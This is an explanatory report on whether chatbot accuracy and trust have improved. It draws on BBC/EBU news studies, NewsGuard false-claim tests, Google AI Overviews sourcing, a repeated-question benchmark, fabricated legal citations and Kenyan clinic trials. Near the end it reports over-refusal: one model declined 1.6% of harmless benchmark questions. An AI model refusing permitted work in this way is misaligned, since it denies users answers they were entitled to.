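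Such a test would still measure only what ChatGPT writes. In the Oxford medical trial, people often failed to act on correct suggestions, and someone in crisis may find it even harder. To learn whether a repair helps, researchers would need to find out, with people's consent, how often those who saw a hotline number called it and whether they were safer afterwards.

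## Whether accuracy and public trust have improved

OpenAI's work on crisis conversations addressed one kind of failure in one product. Researchers have to repeat the same measurement on later versions to learn whether chatbots have become more reliable in general, and a few groups have done this for news, search summaries and easy questions. Accuracy has mostly improved, but chatbots now answer questions they used to decline, and the sources cited in Google's search summaries support fewer of the correct answers than before.

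### Two rounds of news questions

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and had journalists assess the answers. It repeated the exercise in May and June 2025 as part of a larger project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares 362 answers from the BBC's first round with 237 from its second.

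| Significant problem | Answers affected, December 2024 | Answers affected, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce an overall fall this large. The fall in accuracy problems is less certain, because samples of this size would differ by six points or more about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell the most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

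The BBC also switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to the free versions in the second. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the improvement. The news had also changed between rounds, and some stories are harder to explain than others.

In the wider 2025 project, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The most common cause was poor sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. The models tested are now well out of date. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis,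 which would show whether newer models do better.

### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots gained web search and almost stopped refusing to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that these changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also spread more misinformation.

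The table assumes that every response that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer corrected it:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

On this reading, both correct and false answers became more common. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline figure suggests. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how heavily false answers are penalized, as it does when developers grade guesses. If a correction scores one point and declining to answer scores zero, the average score per hundred questions rose from 51 to 65. If repeating a falsehood also loses a point, the score fell from 33 to 30.

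NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% across 11 chatbots for January 2026. This may be an improvement, but NewsGuard used only ten false claims, all taken from current news. If every chatbot had repeated one especially convincing claim, that alone would have added ten percentage points.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a July 2026 test that compared chatbots with search engines. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots corrected the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of search results left stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and AI search summaries did worse than either.

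The result is not comparable with NewsGuard's series because the questions and scoring were different. However, it shows that a chatbot with a substantial failure rate can still be a better starting point than a list of links.

After NPR told Microsoft which searches in its test had produced bad summaries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those searches, but this covered only the known errors. Publicly correcting a falsehood may not be enough either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

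### Google's search summaries

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced the underlying Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. Both tests used the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Wrong answers therefore became about 40% less common.

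Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported each correct answer. They failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. The share of all summaries that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

October 2025: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 40%

Oumi gives the later figure as 39%. An unsupported statement may still be true, but readers cannot confirm it by following the links. Readers know that roughly one summary in ten is wrong, but they are less likely than before to find out which ones.

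Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard, because OpenAI chose ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. Oumi used AI models to grade the answers and the sources, though it checked a small sample by hand. It looked only at the passages Google cited, and Google may have drawn on others. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used to check sources.

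Oumi found that about a third of the individual claims in the summaries lacked support, whereas a study from Washington University in St. Louis put the figure at about one in nine, according to NPR.

Hallucination rates in tests of the models themselves have not fallen steadily. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis. But ChatGPT's rate on SimpleQA rose slightly with the crisis-response update of October 2025.

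### Easy questions, asked again and again

Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models stay right when someone repeats an easy question or changes it slightly. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. In one question, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

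The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which counts a group of four questions as correct only if the model answers every question correctly on all four tries.

Users feel the second figure because they seldom ask a chatbot only one question. Someone who uses a chatbot to read delivery labels every morning needs all of them to be right, since one mistake sends a parcel to the wrong address. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting 16 right in a row would be:

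0.97^16 = 61%

The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Users could avoid those questions if they could identify them, but the pattern is hard to learn. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A person who sees a chatbot count mugs correctly in three pictures has little reason to expect a mistake in the fourth.

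Kelly and colleagues tested several older models alongside their successors, which makes it possible to compare versions on identical questions:

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

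All three newer models were more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra gained only one point on a single try but nine points on all 16 tries, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown little of the improvement.

The test makes errors look more common than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several models from earlier in 2026 had answered wrong. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions in each group right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

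### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of similar decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

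The database held 129 cases around mid-2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October (Vaquill, 2026). The average therefore rose from just under four new entries a day to five. Britain has had fewer cases. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

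These numbers do not show that AI has become less accurate. A running total can only go up, and the number of new cases depends on several things besides the error rate:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share nobody corrects before filing × share a court identifies and Charlotin records

The number of court filings with invented citations can rise even if the rate falls. If people write a million filings with AI and one in a thousand reaches a court with an invented citation, there will be 1,000 bad filings. If the rate halves but people write four million filings, there will be 2,000. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented cases. They often rule months after a filing, so recent rulings partly reflect older tools.

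AI use has certainly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, whom the survey does not cover. Without knowing how many filings people write with AI, nobody can turn the count into an error rate. The count is still a fair measure of the burden on courts, which have to deal with each bad filing however many good ones there are.

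### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Deployed systems can also prevent human errors. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build an assistant called AI Consult. It checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to an AI assistant. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the assistant. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better results. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in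 the other group. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff helped write the paper.

The rollout is also good evidence for learning from limited use. Penda had tested the assistant extensively and fixed a fault that caused repeated red alerts. Staff who watched clinicians at work discovered only after launch that its answers often came too late, because so many people were using it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also found that clinicians often ignored good advice, so it began coaching them, and the assistant's benefits grew. Among clinicians with access, the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors.

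A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026), measured the effect on patients more carefully. It followed patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI assistant and for 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians saw different numbers of patients at each clinic, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the assistant helped patients recover.

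It did improve the clinicians' recorded work. Experts were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had it. The experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. As in the Oxford medical trial, people did not act on much of what the model got right.

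The trial may also have been too small. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a trial in a setting like this would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit to them.

### Whether trust follows accuracy

The EBU report cites a BBC survey, published at the same time, in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Complete trust was unwarranted, since 20% of the AI assistants' answers in the EBU study had significant accuracy problems, although answering a question about breaking news is harder than summarising a document.

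A single survey can't show whether trust rose or fell as the assistants improved. Growing use isn't a reliable measure of trust either, because people can use a tool without trusting it. Hicks notes that many law students worry about relying on AI, even though nearly all the summer associates in the survey used it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, now often prefers chatbots to search engines for finding sources outside his own field. He also asks them to recheck the evidence after their first answer, because the second is usually better.

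If people check less as chatbots improve, they may believe as many errors as before. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a user checks half of them and catches every error in that half. About ten errors remain. If the chatbot improves to 90 right answers and the user stops checking, ten errors still remain. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to measure the accuracy of the same products each year and record how often people accept right and wrong answers, not just ask people whether they trust AI.

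Mistakes can also damage trust in organisations that did not make them. In the BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### What caused the improvement

Humanity's First Exam provides the best evidence that the models themselves have improved. Kelly and colleagues tested the models without web search, other tools or standing instructions, so none of these can explain why Claude Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1. But the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the human feedback developers use in training and how much came from better pre-training.

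Kelly and colleagues isolated the effect of longer reasoning by running the same models at different effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35% of groups at low effort and in 68% at the highest effort. Extra reasoning helped much less on vision tasks, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score by three points, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

Guardrails slightly lowered some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which reduced its score on all 16 tries from 67.4% to 63.0%. The exam's questions were all harmless, so it cannot measure what refusals prevented elsewhere.

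The effect of web search is harder to determine. NewsGuard blames it for much of the rise in false claims, because chatbots began treating unreliable websites as credible. But the chatbots also stopped declining questions over the same period, and NewsGuard did not test them with search switched off. In NPR's test, chatbots with web search beat ordinary search results. This shows that they can use the web well, but the test does not show how they would have done without web search.

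The contribution of users' feedback is the least clear. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds of the BBC's research, and its accuracy on news did not improve even though OpenAI updated the model between rounds. This is only weak evidence that adjusting an existing model does little for accuracy, because the BBC also switched from the business version of ChatGPT to the free one.

A company could separate these causes by testing an old and a new model on the same questions, each with and without web search. It could measure the effect of feedback by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with users' ratings and one without. If the copy trained on ratings were more accurate, the company would still need to repeat the experiment with volunteers' ratings to learn whether the feedback had to come from a public release.
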